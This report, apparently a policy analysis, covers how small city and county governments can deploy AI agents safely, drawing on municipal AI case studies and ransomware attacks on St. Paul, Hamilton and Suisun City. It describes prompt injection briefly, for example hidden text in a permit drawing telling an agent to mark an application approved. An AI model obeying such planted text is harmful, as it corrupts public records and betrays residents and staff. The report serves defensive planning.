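# Safe Deployment of AI Agents by Under-Resourced City and County Governments

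## What AI agents are and what city halls use them for

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software. It can search a permit database, write an email or change a record. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Cities and counties first used these models to help staff write and to answer residents' questions. Some now let them handle tasks such as recording graffiti complaints or sorting incoming messages.

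Most local governments have very few people to oversee AI agents. Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, nearly 90% of them with fewer than 10,000 residents. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) describes boroughs and townships where a handful of employees manage everything from procurement to payroll. Local governments are also regular targets of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. An agent with access to a town's email and records may save a small office a lot of typing, but it also gives attackers another account to take over and can make mistakes faster than two or three people can catch them.

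The example town used in this report is invented. It has 15,000 residents, two IT staff and no security specialist. It runs one agent, which sorts incoming service requests (a pothole, a missed bin collection, a roaming dog) and drafts replies to people who ask about permits.

### One email, two systems

Suppose a resident of the example town applied last week to build a deck. She now writes to the permit office, attaches a drawing, and asks whether the town needs anything else from her.

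A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language but changes nothing in other systems. If a resident asks the chatbot on the town's website about her deck permit application, it searches the published rules and replies that a deck needs a permit and that the application must include a site plan. That may well be correct, but it tells her nothing about her own application. A clerk still has to open her email, find the file and write back.

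The agent opens the email attachment, looks up her application by address, and compares the drawing with the town's checklist. The drawing doesn't show the distance from the deck to the property line, so the agent drafts a reply asking for the measurement and changes the application's status to "waiting for applicant". A clerk reads the draft and sends it.

The language model inside the agent still produces only text. Some of that text is a request, such as "find the application for this address", which ordinary software around the model carries out in the permit system. The software passes the result back to the model, which writes the next request, and the loop runs until the model reports the task complete. A tool is any outside program, database or account that an agent can call in this way to read or act. The same model can therefore be harmless in one town and dangerous in another,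 depending on the tools each town connects to it.

| Part of the agent | What it does | In the example town |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the material and writes the next step | A commercial language model that the vendor supplies |
| Instructions | Set the job and its limits | "Draft replies about permits. Never promise approval." |
| Tools | Let the agent read or act outside itself | The permit inbox, the permit database, the service-request queue |
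| Memory | Keeps earlier messages and results for later steps | The resident's address, her file number, the missing measurement |
| Login | Fixes which records the agent may open or change | An account that can read permit files and update their status |

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued in May 2026, divides agents into similar parts and treats outside data sources and planning as separate parts. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including CISA, the US federal body that advises local governments on cyber defence. The guidance defines agents partly by their ability to take on a loosely specified goal and pursue it without continuous human intervention. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

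Prompt injection is a greater risk with an agent than with a chatbot. It is text placed in an email, form or web page that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. The model receives both the town's instructions and a resident's attachment as text, and cannot reliably tell which words it should follow. A line of tiny white type in a deck drawing could read "mark this application approved", and an agent whose login can change an application's status might do so. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that leads an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware. Prompt injection can also make a chatbot give a false answer or expose whatever it can read, but the chatbot cannot alter files.

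### What cities let these systems do

The label "agent" is a poor guide to what a product can do. Maricopa County, Arizona, uses it for an assistant that only answers questions. *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) quotes an unnamed interviewee who had seen two or three British councils use "AI agents" that read a draft business case and list what is missing. Both are chatbots as this report uses the term. It is more informative to classify systems by what they can change, and most municipal AI systems can change little.

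Staff drafting aids are the most common kind. Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies from British councils and found that the largest group, 30 of them, involved generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) for jobs such as note-taking, translation and report drafting. Councils named Microsoft Copilot most often, largely because they already paid for Microsoft's office software and could add Copilot without a new purchase.

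Central Oregon fits the pattern. The Source, a local newspaper, reported in June 2026 that about 400 of the City of Bend's 800 employees had asked for the chatbot Copilot. For about 60 of them, it can also draw on their own documents, calendars and spreadsheets, which makes mistakes in file permissions matter more. Staff used Copilot to rewrite technical pages of the city's website at an eighth-grade reading level, and subject experts checked the results. Deschutes County, which includes Bend, has two chatbots for research and data analysis. KBND, a local radio station, reported that county policy requires training before use and a human check of whatever the software writes. In both places, a person decides whether to use the output. Officials told The Source that the tools had saved hours of staff time, but they cited no measurement.

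Such claims are common, but few come with figures. Hutt City Council in New Zealand reports that one automation in its permit work saves three to five minutes per invoice. Fenning found a lack of robust quantitative evidence across the British cases, although the gains looked real for note-taking and transcription, where an officer can easily check the output. Time savings reduced spending only where a council could cut an outside bill, such as a translation contract.

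Chatbots for residents carry a different risk, because no employee reads the answer first. The newest ones can consult maps. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that Maricopa County launched one called Mari in June 2026 after testing 11,000 prompts. When a resident gives an address and asks for the nearest county facility, Mari converts the address to a point on the map, calculates the distance to each facility in the county's data, and returns the closest. It keeps the address in memory during the conversation, so the resident doesn't have to retype it to ask another question about the same property. Mari cannot change county records, but the county keeps the conversations for about 13 months.

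The county counts an average of 706 users a month and more than 12,000 questions since launch, 14% of them about property taxes or tax payments. Those figures measure use but not accuracy, which is harder to establish and is where New York City's MyCity chatbot failed. Washington, D.C., has launched its own map-linked assistant. Neither Bend nor Deschutes County had launched a chatbot for residents by June 2026, though the county was working on one.

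British councils use both voice and text chatbots to answer routine questions and direct people to the right service. Fenning counted seven voice-based systems and ten text-based ones among the case studies. In the London boroughs of Richmond and Wandsworth, a voice bot phones residents who are waiting for support and asks about their current situation. This saves staff from collecting the information themselves, but a misheard answer could mislead an official about someone in need.

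Ask Auckland Council, an assistant launched in April 2026, can also file reports of problems such as graffiti, illegal dumping, roaming dogs and missed bin collections. A resident describes the problem or uploads a photo, and the assistant asks follow-up questions and submits a finished report to staff. Auckland Council tells users that the assistant "does not make decisions, enforce rules or take action", but in reply to an official-information request, Auckland Council (2026) called it an "AI Agent". Both descriptions are defensible, because the assistant can add an entry to the council's work queue, which a chatbot cannot do, but it can do little else in other systems.

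This case also has the best numbers, though they all come from the council itself. Auckland Council's *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request* (2026) reports more than 4,000 filed problems and more than 10,000 sessions by 20 June. It estimates that a user saves eight to nine minutes compared with calling the contact centre. If all 4,000 people would otherwise have phoned, the assistant saved residents, not council staff, 530 to 600 hours in about two months. But some of those people would surely have used the council's existing web forms instead. In early public testing, 80% of users found the assistant easy or very easy to use, compared with 42% for the existing channels.

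The council has claimed much less for staff. It attributed no job gains or losses to the tool. By mid-February 2026, it had spent about NZ$1 million on the tool and other improvements to how it handles complaints. A town of 15,000 could not spend that much and would have to buy or borrow something similar.

Routing comes closer to what the example town wants. Auckland's regional transport agency uses an AI tool to assign each message from its website to a category of support ticket, according to Auckland Transport's *Terms of use for the AT website contact us function*. The tickets then go to the relevant team or contractor. The tool doesn't reply to residents or resolve complaints, but the category it assigns determines who sees the message first. A report of a broken traffic signal that is filed as a parking complaint may wait for days. The share of messages that reach the wrong team is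 therefore the figure to ask for.

Permit review involves the most consequential decisions, even where the software itself changes no record. Julie Workman, a real-estate lawyer, told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that Los Angeles City Planning is experimenting with programs that check developers' plans against zoning and building codes and flag possible problems. Workman expects shorter reviews for routine housing applications but did not say how much time had been saved. An error here does more harm than a misrouted complaint, because a reviewer who trusts the software may approve an unsafe plan if it misses a violation, and a false flag can delay a lawful one.

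None of these systems combines the three things that the example town's agent does: sort requests, draft replies and update records. Advocates want agents to do much more. Data-Smart's *The Agentic City*, a proposal from a Harvard programme on city government, describes future agents that would route requests across agencies and guide residents through complicated procedures from start to finish. A small town that buys an agent today will find little published experience from similar places.

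### How common the use is

The most relevant survey for small towns, by Silva and colleagues, covers 35 volunteer respondents in Pennsylvania, mostly senior staff in municipalities of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly. More than half said their workplace had rolled out a product such as Copilot, yet more than a quarter also did town work through free personal accounts, which the town cannot monitor. Most had no policy on generative AI. Each respondent shifts a percentage by almost three points, so these results are better read as a description of some offices than as a national rate.

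Other surveys limited to local government suggest the same, though they also have weaknesses. *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026) reports that 44% of the 54 city officials surveyed by Tyler Technologies, which sells software to local governments, were experimenting with generative AI tools such as chatbots and content drafting. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) drew on a December 2025 survey of IT executives and concluded that adoption is progressing but gaps in readiness hold counties back. The change since 2024 looks large. In spring 2024, ICMA, the association of city and county managers, surveyed 635 local governments for *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* and found that 48% gave AI a low priority and 19% gave it none.

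The National League of Cities says 96% of mayors are interested in AI, but only 9% of local governments report having a formal policy for using it internally, according to Jordan (2026) in *How NLC’s AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*. These figures come from older surveys, and the policy figure in particular may have risen since.

The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) covers a larger, though ageing, survey of English councils, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 104 responses. Only 5% of those councils were neither using nor exploring AI, while 52% said they were just starting out. *AI use increases but barriers remain*, an article in The MJ that appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than four in five used generative AI and that about a third said staff productivity had improved, though this is the councils'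 own assessment.

Several widely quoted American figures mix in state agencies, which usually have bigger budgets and more specialists than a town does:

- EY, the consulting firm, surveyed 300 government IT decision-makers in 2025, half of them in state government. Of the whole group, 39% said that their agency used generative AI.
- MissionSquare Research Institute asked about 2,000 state and local employees about their own habits. ICMA reports that 46% used AI at work and 17% used it daily. In ICMA's *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, the institute's Gerald Young adds that 28% said people rarely or never reviewed the results.
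- NEOGOV, a vendor of personnel software, surveyed more than 4,200 public employees for its 2026 report and put active use at 21% of agencies.

The gap between 21% and 46% exists partly because the survey questions differed. An employee who tries ChatGPT once a month counts as a user in one survey, even if the employer may truthfully say in another that the agency has not adopted AI.

These percentages all describe AI in general or generative AI, and none separates agents from chatbots. According to Smart Cities Dive, the market research firm IDC predicts that 65% of cities worldwide will deploy agents by 2027, but this is the one prominent figure about agents, and it is a forecast. The Pennsylvania respondents reported more modest uses of AI in the summer of 2026, mostly writing, summarising and taking meeting notes.

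## What ransomware attacks on cities have shown

Few local governments have run AI agents long enough to learn how they fail, but many have seen their computers fail under ransomware, which strikes the same inboxes, permit systems and payment systems that an agent would use. These attacks have kept city halls closed for weeks, put Social Security numbers online and forced 911 dispatchers out of their building. They are good evidence about which defences fail in city governments, but weaker evidence about agents.

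### How an attack unfolds

A ransom note usually comes near the end of an attack. In the example town, the stages might run as follows, though real attackers skip some or change the order:

1. Entry: a clerk follows a link in a fake invoice and types her password into a false login page.
2. Stolen accounts: the attackers sign in as the clerk, then look for a login with more power, such as the one that runs the town's backups.
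3. Spread: they use that login to reach other machines. On a flat network, where every computer can connect to every other, they can get from the permit office to the police records without meeting a barrier.
4. Theft: they copy files to their own computers, so that they can threaten to publish them.
5. Attack on the backups: they delete or lock the spare copies, because a town that can restore its files has less reason to pay.
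6. Encryption: they scramble the files on the town's servers, often at night or over a weekend.
7. Demand: they leave a note asking for money.
8. Recovery: the town rebuilds its servers, changes its passwords and works on paper in the meantime.

Minnesota has the most useful data on the early stages. Since December 2024, state law has required cities, counties, schools and their contractors to report cyber incidents. Minnesota IT Services' *Cybersecurity Incident Report* (2026) covers 269 reports from the first year, of which 156 (58%) involved a compromised account or password. The state also offers local governments round-the-clock computer monitoring, which stopped six critical incidents in 2025, all involving stolen credentials. Most stolen passwords never lead to ransomware, but a town that notices one at the second stage still has time to prevent the later ones.

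### St. Paul, July 2025

St. Paul, Minnesota, has about 300,000 residents and far more technical staff than the example town. *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), which the city submitted to state legislators, lists the defences the city had before the attack. It had employed a chief information security officer since 2022. It trained staff to recognise phishing, ran software that looked for suspicious activity on its computers, and kept backups disconnected from the network. Anyone connecting from outside needed a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password (multi-factor authentication). A town of 15,000 may have none of these defences, so St. Paul's losses are a poor guide to the worst that could happen there.

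The first warning came on Friday, July 25, 2025, from a backup server at the regional water utility. Monitoring software flagged unusual behaviour involving privileged service accounts. A service account is a login for a program instead of a person, and a privileged one can open files or change settings that ordinary staff cannot. The city deactivated the accounts, isolated the affected servers and checked its backups.

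On Saturday the city confirmed that the attackers still had access, and it hired Moxfive, a company that investigates and contains break-ins. On Sunday it cut off remote access for most employees but left it open for public safety staff. On Monday, July 28, the attackers tried to encrypt the city's virtual servers, which are separate machines simulated in software on shared hardware. The city then shut down its entire network.

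It is unclear how far the encryption got. The city calls it an attempt, while Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025) reports that leaders shut down systems when they detected hackers encrypting data. The public also does not know how the attackers got in. Officials declined to tell Route Fifty, and the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026), which state law required, begins with the compromised accounts and does not explain how they were compromised.

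Three days before the first warning of the St. Paul attack, federal agencies issued an alert about Interlock, the ransomware group that later took credit. The alert described Interlock's use of compromised websites and fake software updates. The group could have used either method in St. Paul, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

The shutdown stopped the attackers but also disrupted many city services. Residents could not pay water bills online or use library Wi-Fi, and some city phones failed, according to CBS News' *Group behind St. Paul cyberattack alleges posting 43 gigabytes of stolen data*. The city kept answering 911 calls, and police and firefighters kept responding. But computers in police cars needed work before they could reconnect to the dispatch system, and this took until August 5. The city paid employees on time on August 8, with printed pay statements. Suppliers had to register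 again for electronic payments, and about 500 of the 2,000 the city contacted had done so by August 6.

St. Paul also had help that a small town cannot count on. On July 29 the mayor declared a local emergency and the governor called in the Minnesota National Guard's cyber team. Its 34 members spent 17 days on the mission, much of it installing monitoring software on city devices. The installation was 81% complete by August 6. Jaime Wascalus, the city's chief information officer, later said the staff were excellent but too few. Minnesota IT Services notes that the team had never helped a local government respond to a cyber incident before. The agency also calls technical help during an active attack one of the largest gaps for small and rural governments.

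The city could no longer trust its employees' passwords. From August 10 to 12, it brought more than 3,000 staff to an auditorium to reset their passwords in person and have their devices scanned. Emailing reset links would have been easier, but a link could have gone to an intruder who still controlled the account.

MPR News' *St. Paul continues to grapple with ransomware attack* (2025) reported that on August 10 the deputy mayor, Jaime Tincher, said the city had found no evidence of data theft. Interlock published 43 gigabytes of city files the next day. Tincher had described what investigators knew, but they were still wrong 16 days after the first warning. A city that announces early that no data was stolen should expect to correct itself.

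The stolen files came mostly from a shared drive in the parks department. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul doesn’t pay ransom for cyberattack* (2025) puts the city's total data at 153 terabytes, so the thieves published about 0.03% of it. Those files still held personal information, including some Social Security numbers, on 12,484 people, among them employees, volunteers and participants in parks programmes. The city needed an outside company to identify the people in the files, and it reported the final count on July 2, 2026, almost 11 months after the leak.

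St. Paul refused to pay, and its backups made that possible. Although the attackers had reached a backup server, clean copies from July 25 survived, and the city rebuilt from them. But the backups could not undo the theft, and recovery was still slow. Ramsey County and other partners restored their email connections only after August 20, when an outside firm vouched for the city's email system. Public internet at city buildings returned in mid-September, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul public internet returns, marking milestone in cyberattack response* (2025). By October 22, 89 days after the first warning, the city had restored 75% of its systems.

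The city never restored some of the remaining applications. It had been asking departments for years to replace certain old ones, and the attack forced them to do so. The city launched a new permit and licensing system early, in September, partly to keep those services running.

St. Paul's immediate response cost $2.5 million, more than $2 million of it for services, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026), citing the local television station KSTP. The total includes overtime, consultants and new equipment but not longer-term upgrades. The state authorised $1.2 million in disaster aid (FOX 9, *St. Paul cyberattack*), a little less than half of the $2.5 million. A smaller local government would have fewer devices to clean, but it would still have to hire investigators and lawyers, probably with less time to compare prices.

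### Other cities

The ransom demand is a poor guide to what an attack will cost. Built In's *Lessons From a Major Cyber Attack on a City Government* reports that Atlanta's attackers asked for about $50,000 in 2018, and the city spent at least $2.6 million. Baltimore's attackers asked for $76,000 in 2019, and the attack cost the city more than $18.2 million, nearly 240 times the demand. Comparing these figures overstates what a city would save by paying, because it would still have to find out how the attackers got in, rebuild the affected machines and notify the people whose data was taken. It would also have only the attackers' word that they had deleted the stolen files.

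Four smaller cities reported attacks in 2026. Foster City, California, found ransomware on its network on March 19 and suspended nearly all non-emergency services, according to BeyondMachines' *Foster City Declares State of Emergency Following Paralyzing Ransomware Attack*. Suisun City, California, and Fort Scott, Kansas, reported attacks in August, and Vicksburg, Mississippi, reported one around the start of October.

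| City | Services lost | Recovery | Demand | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2018 | Online bill payment, court business | Months for some systems | About $50,000 | At least $2.6 million |
| Baltimore, 2019 | Email, property sales, water billing | About three months for water billing | $76,000 | More than $18.2 million |
| St. Paul, July 2025 | Online water payments, library Wi-Fi, some phones | 75% of systems after 89 days | Undisclosed; the city refused | $2.5 million for the immediate response |
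| Foster City, March 2026 | Nearly all non-emergency services | Weeks | — | — |
| Suisun City, August 2026 | The whole network, including 911 dispatch | City Hall fully open in September; dispatchers still displaced in late November | Undisclosed | — |
| Fort Scott, August 2026 | City Hall and the core network | Systems restored by August 23 | — | — |
| Vicksburg, October 2026 | Utility payments | — | — | — |

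Suisun City, with about 29,000 residents, comes closest of these to being an under-resourced town with a full public account of its attack. KQED's *Suisun City Declares State of Emergency After Cyberattack* reported that malicious software hit the city's systems at about 5:45 on a Friday morning. The city shut down its network to contain the damage, and its dispatchers moved to the county's emergency centre. For months, officials spoke only of malware and a "cybersecurity incident". In November, City Manager Bret Prebula confirmed that hackers had encrypted city files and demanded a ransom, according to Focal News' *Bay Area Cities Hit by Ransomware as Hackers Target Public Agencies* (2026). He would not say how much they demanded or whether the city had paid.

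Local News Matters' *Our records are hostage* (2026) reported that the council scheduled an emergency meeting on the demand for 8 a.m. on the Tuesday after the attack. That gave elected officials four days to prepare for a decision most had probably never faced. Meanwhile, the planning, building, housing, finance and public works departments were closed to the public, according to Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026). When the payment counter reopened, residents could pay there only by cash or cheque for a time, though they could pay by card online.

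A city can reopen its offices or restore some services before it has fully recovered from an attack. CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident* (2026) reported that City Hall fully reopened in September. But more than three months after the attack, Suisun City's dispatchers were still working from the county's centre, and the city hoped to be fully operational by early 2027. In Foster City, phones and email returned before online services did, according to Particle.news' *Foster City Restores Phones and Email After Ransomware Attack*.

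Fort Scott, which is smaller than the example town, lost less to ransomware than Suisun City did. *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack* (Topping, 2026) reports that the attack shut down City Hall and the core network, but that the public safety and industrial control systems, which the city had isolated, stayed online. Suisun City lost 911 routing and dispatch along with everything else. Isolation is the most likely reason for the difference, though the comparison doesn't prove it because the attacks may have differed in other ways. Isolation also doesn't depend on having a large staff at the time of an attack.

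The public learns least about how attackers got in. Vicksburg's mayor, Willis Thompson, said the city would release no technical details that could interfere with the investigation or the recovery (Greig, 2026, *Mississippi mayor says ransomware incident led city to shut down systems*). Withholding such details is sensible in the first weeks, but doing so a year later, as in St. Paul, mostly prevents other cities from checking whether they have the same vulnerability.

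### Counting the attacks

National ransomware figures are too broad for a town to judge its own risk. Focal News reported that the FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, about ten a day and over 50% more than in 2022. That count covers companies, hospitals and all other types of victims, but only those who filed complaints. The same article cites an investigation that found at least 60 public institutions in the San Francisco Bay Area had been targets of cyberattacks since 2019. This figure is more relevant to a city, but it includes universities and health plans, and it counts payment fraud and data theft as well as ransomware.

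Reports of a surge rest partly on news of incidents that happened close together. *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident* (Coker, 2026) reports that incidents hit two other local authorities in the same week as the Suisun City attack. Three in a week is alarming, but nobody can say how unusual it is without a consistent count for earlier years.

Minnesota requires public bodies and their contractors to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if criminal justice data is affected, but many incidents went unreported in the law's first year. Between December 2024 and November 2025, the state received six reports of ransomware. It identified nearly 70 ransomware events by checking public sources, threat intelligence and the websites where criminals post stolen data. More than 40 of them were in local governments or schools. If those 40 were all real and reportable,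 only about one in seven was reported through the official channel.

The true share could be higher or lower. Criminals exaggerate, and a gang may list a school district as a victim after breaking into one of its suppliers. But a town that pays quickly and keeps quiet may appear in neither count. Minnesota IT Services suggests several reasons for not reporting, including short staffing, ignorance of the law and fear for the town's reputation. In at least one major incident that affected many local governments, a vendor failed to report even after hearing about the law.

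Counties filed 69 of the 269 reports, and cities and townships filed 53, although Minnesota has only 87 counties and many hundreds of cities and townships. The low municipal figure probably reflects which governments have someone available to fill in the form, so it doesn't show that counties face more risk.

Cost figures have a similar bias, because public bodies that can produce an itemised cost tend to be large. The Minnesota report cites research that puts the average cost of a data breach at a public body above $2.8 million, close to St. Paul's bill. The example town should not budget for that average, nor should it assume that its own bill would shrink in proportion to its population.

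### Attackers' use of AI

Attackers use AI, but there is little public evidence that it caused any particular attack on a city. Smart Cities Dive reports that some experts attribute the rise in municipal incidents to AI making attacks more efficient. One, Bhavesh Vadhani of the consulting firm CohnReznick, said that technology had "lowered the barrier to entry". This is plausible, but Vadhani's firm sells security advice, and the article gives no case in which investigators found that attackers had used AI.

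Suisun City shows how quickly people form suspicions when evidence is missing. Weeks before the attack, the city approved a contract to strengthen its cyber defences, and California law required it to post the agenda online. The attackers struck days before the new protections were due to start. Prebula suspects that they found the agenda, perhaps with AI that can read every council's papers in seconds. He offered no evidence, and the city could not confirm that AI played any part. A language model could search agendas that way, but a patient criminal could also search them by hand, and plenty of cities are attacked without having announced anything.

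AI companies have better evidence because they can see how customers use their models. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, and extort them. It separately said that state-sponsored hackers had used its technology against technology companies, financial institutions and other organisations, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. These are one company's accounts of its own product, and neither identifies a city hall as a victim, but they show that AI can carry out parts of a real break-in as well as write a convincing email.

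Convincing emails may still matter more to a small town. Minnesota IT Services reports that attackers have adopted generative AI to improve the speed, scale and realism of their work, especially when deceiving people. It bases this on national threat research, not its own incidents. Its reporting form lists 11 kinds of incident, none of which concerns AI, so Minnesota's statistics don't measure how often AI helped an attacker or how often a public body's own AI system caused an incident.

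Ransomware crews attacked Atlanta and Baltimore years before ChatGPT existed, so they don't need AI. But AI may leave cities less time to respond. St. Paul had three days between the first warning and the attempted encryption, and it used them to hire help, restrict access and check its backups. If attackers can get through the stages between break-in and encryption in hours, a town whose two IT staff go home on Friday may not learn of the break-in until the ransom note arrives. California's governor responded to the Suisun City attack with a programme that directs state agencies to expand AI-based defences, including for local governments. In August 2026 the programme was too new to have results.

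### From ransomware to agents

None of these cities has publicly traced its attack to an AI agent. This is only mildly reassuring, because cities rarely publish how attackers got in and few cities run agents yet. The case for caution therefore rests on comparing agents to what attackers have already abused, and the comparison is much closer in some respects than in others.

An AI agent signs in with a service account, the same kind of login that set off the first alarm in the ransomware attack on St. Paul. Multi-factor authentication protects people's accounts well, and Hamilton, Ontario, lost an insurance claim after a ransomware attack because it had not fully introduced it. But this protection usually requires a person to enter a code or press a key, and nobody is there to do that for an agent sorting messages at 3 a.m. The town has to protect the agent's account in other ways, chiefly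 by limiting what it can open.

Suppose the example town's IT staff, in a hurry, let the agent share the administrator login that already runs the backups. The agent would work on the first day, but anyone who took it over would skip the first two stages of an attack and start with administrator access to every server. If the agent instead has its own login, which can only read the permit inbox and update permit files, a takeover exposes only the inbox and those files. The takeover would also be easier to notice, because that login should never try to reach the police records. With a shared login, nobody could tell whether the agent, the backup software or an intruder had made the attempt.

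The lesson about flat networks also applies to agents, because an agent can connect systems that a town has kept separate. The permit inbox accepts mail from anyone, while the permit database should accept changes only from staff. An agent that works with both links them, and if the town later gives it access to the payment system, it links that too. A firewall will not block this, because the town has approved each connection. Fort Scott's isolated systems would have been less isolated if an agent had been both reading email and adjusting the controls on those systems.

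Backups matter for agents too, but ransomware is a misleading model of what goes wrong. A ransomware attack is obvious because encrypted files don't open. If an agent marks the wrong applications as complete, the database still opens normally, and the nightly backup copies the errors. If the agent updates ten permit files each working day and gets one in 20 wrong, ten of its 200 changes will be wrong after four weeks. Restoring the database from before the agent started would remove those ten errors, but also the 190 correct updates and whatever the clerks had done in the meantime. To let a clerk reverse the bad changes individually, the town needs a list of every change with the old and new values, which an ordinary backup does not provide.

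Late detection is probably a bigger problem with an agent. Minnesota IT Services says its monitoring service does not detect compromised accounts or passwords, because it looks for malicious behaviour on the computers. An agent following a prompt injection would be even harder to spot, because it would use the correct login, from the usual place, to do something its permissions allow. If it changed an application's status, for example, only someone who knew the application lacked a site plan would see the problem.

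Two measures that worked in St. Paul might not stop an AI agent. The city stopped the attackers by shutting down its network, but many agents run on the vendor's computers and reach a town's email over the internet, so an agent could keep running after the town unplugged its own servers. St. Paul's Microsoft email and office system, which also runs outside city buildings, was still available after the city cut off remote access for most staff. The city also brought 3,000 employees to an auditorium to reset their passwords, but that would not cancel the digital key that a program uses. Somebody has to know where that key is and how to cancel it.

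A vendor that serves many local governments is another shared weakness. In 2019, attackers reached more than 20 Texas local governments through one company that managed their computers. An agent vendor that holds logins for many towns would be a similar target.

The comparison between ransomware and agent errors fails in other ways. Ransomware crews want money and look for the most powerful account they can find. An agent that misreads a deck drawing has no such aim, and its mistake will usually stay within the permit files, so St. Paul's $2.5 million is not an estimate of what an agent's error would cost. Counts of ransomware attacks show that criminals are interested in local governments, not how often agents fail. St. Paul also taught employees to be suspicious of strange emails, and a town can do the same, but training employees does not change how an agent handles those emails.

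An agent with its own narrow login probably adds little ransomware risk, because attackers already have dozens of clerks to deceive, and a clerk's login may give more access than the agent's. The risk is greater if the agent can read every mailbox or shares an administrator's login. Its account would then be among the most valuable in the town, and the agent would be reading messages from strangers all day.

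## Deciding whether a city is ready, and for which task

Giving an agent a login with limited access keeps its mistakes small only if someone sets up the login properly and notices when something goes wrong. In a town with two IT staff, that person also has other duties, such as fixing printers. The town should therefore assess what it can already do before choosing a task for the agent.

### Staff and money

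Recent surveys provide more information about confidence and budgets than about headcounts. The most prominent is the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, by the association of state chief information officers and a consulting firm. Starting in late October 2025, it polled the security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Of these 52 officials, 63% had little or no confidence that local governments and public colleges protect information from cyberthreats, up from 35% in 2022.

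That is the opinion of about 33 people on institutions they don't run, and it covers local governments and state universities together. When asked about the security practices of local governments alone, 43% were not very confident, 45% were somewhat confident and nobody was very confident. The rise since 2022 may reflect worse threats as much as weaker local security, because the share of chiefs who were extremely or very confident that their own state's information was safe also fell, from 48% to 22%.

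Money is also short. MS-ISAC (2025), a nonprofit-run service that warns US state and local governments of threats and helps them with incidents, reported in August that 68% of state, local, tribal and territorial bodies lacked the budget for major security priorities. Its announcement gives no sample size, and MS-ISAC published the figure while calling for more federal support.

Springbrook (2026), which sells finance software to local governments, surveyed nearly 350 of their employees across 2024 and 2025. In 2025, 58% said their security budget had grown, but 23% said their employer provided no routine security training. 40% said their employer had no .gov web address, one of the simplest protections available, or didn't know whether it had one. The share reporting routine training fell from 99% to 72% in a year, which is too steep to be a real change. Probably either different people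 answered or respondents understood the question differently.

None of these surveys measures security staffing, so a town has to calculate its own coverage. If both of the example town's IT staff work the same 40-hour week, nobody technical is on duty for 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76%. Tasks whose errors can wait until Monday are therefore much better candidates for an agent.

### What a missing basic cost Hamilton

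Hamilton, Ontario, has more than half a million residents and had a far larger IT department than a small town's, yet it left a basic protection unfinished for years. On February 25, 2024, attackers who had entered through an internet-facing server disabled about 80% of the city's network, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). The attack disrupted business licensing, property tax, finance and procurement for weeks. The city refused to pay the roughly C$18.5 million the attackers demanded.

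The attackers also tried and failed to destroy all the backups, so Hamilton restored most of its systems. It never recovered some others, including those for permit applications, fire department records and traffic signal management. By July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million, about C$14 million of it on outside experts.

Hamilton's insurer paid nothing. In a report to councillors quoted by Hamilton Independent, a local news site, staff explained that the policy did not cover losses if the root cause was a lack of multi-factor authentication, which the city had not fully introduced. CP24 (2025) reported that staff told councillors the gap was in online services. The city hired lawyers to review the refusal. They concluded that the insurer had applied the policy correctly, and the city did not sue.

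News reports often overstate the cost of that gap by attributing the whole C$18.3 million to it. The insurance claim was for C$5 million, according to CHCH, a local television station, so the city would have had to find more than C$13 million even if the insurer had paid in full. The gap may have cost much more by letting the attackers in, but that is harder to establish. "Root cause" is the wording of an insurance exclusion, and a lawyer's confirmation that the exclusion applies does not show that a second proof of identity would have stopped the attack.

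Hamilton knew about the problem. A staff member told councillors that the insurer had asked for multi-factor authentication in late 2022, more than a year before the attack. Councillor Brad Clark asked how the council was supposed to find out if staff didn't tell it. An audit had warned of critical weaknesses in 2021. According to Hamilton Independent, the city's auditor general later found that staff had not carried out most of its recommendations because they lacked resources, stable leadership and support. Security staff had received no formal training since 2020.

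Hamilton's credit rating fell, which Hamilton Independent described as fallout from the attack. In November 2026, *S&P Maintains Hamilton’s ‘AA+’ Credit Rating* (Coleman, 2026) reported that the city could face another downgrade if it doesn't bring its late financial audits up to date. The attack hit the finance systems, but the late audits may have other causes. The auditor general has since finished a fourth and final report, on how the city governs and pays for its recovery, according to the City of Hamilton's *Office of the Auditor General completes four-phase Cyber Security Follow-Up Audit*.

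Hamilton has since introduced multi-factor authentication, hired its first chief information security officer and renewed its insurance. A town that plans to use an agent should first read its own policy and ask the insurer in writing whether an agent's account, which has no person to enter a code, would breach a requirement for multi-factor authentication. Hamilton's experience suggests that asking could save the town millions.

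### Five conditions before an agent gets a login

The attacks on Hamilton, St. Paul and other cities point to five things a town should have in place before it buys an agent. They are worth having even if it never buys one.

| Condition | What the example town should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Every employee, contractor and administrator needs a second proof to sign in from outside, without exceptions |
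| Tested offline backups | In the past three months, IT restored the permit database from a disconnected copy and timed the work |
| Inventory of accounts | A list of every login, human or software, with its owner and what it can open |
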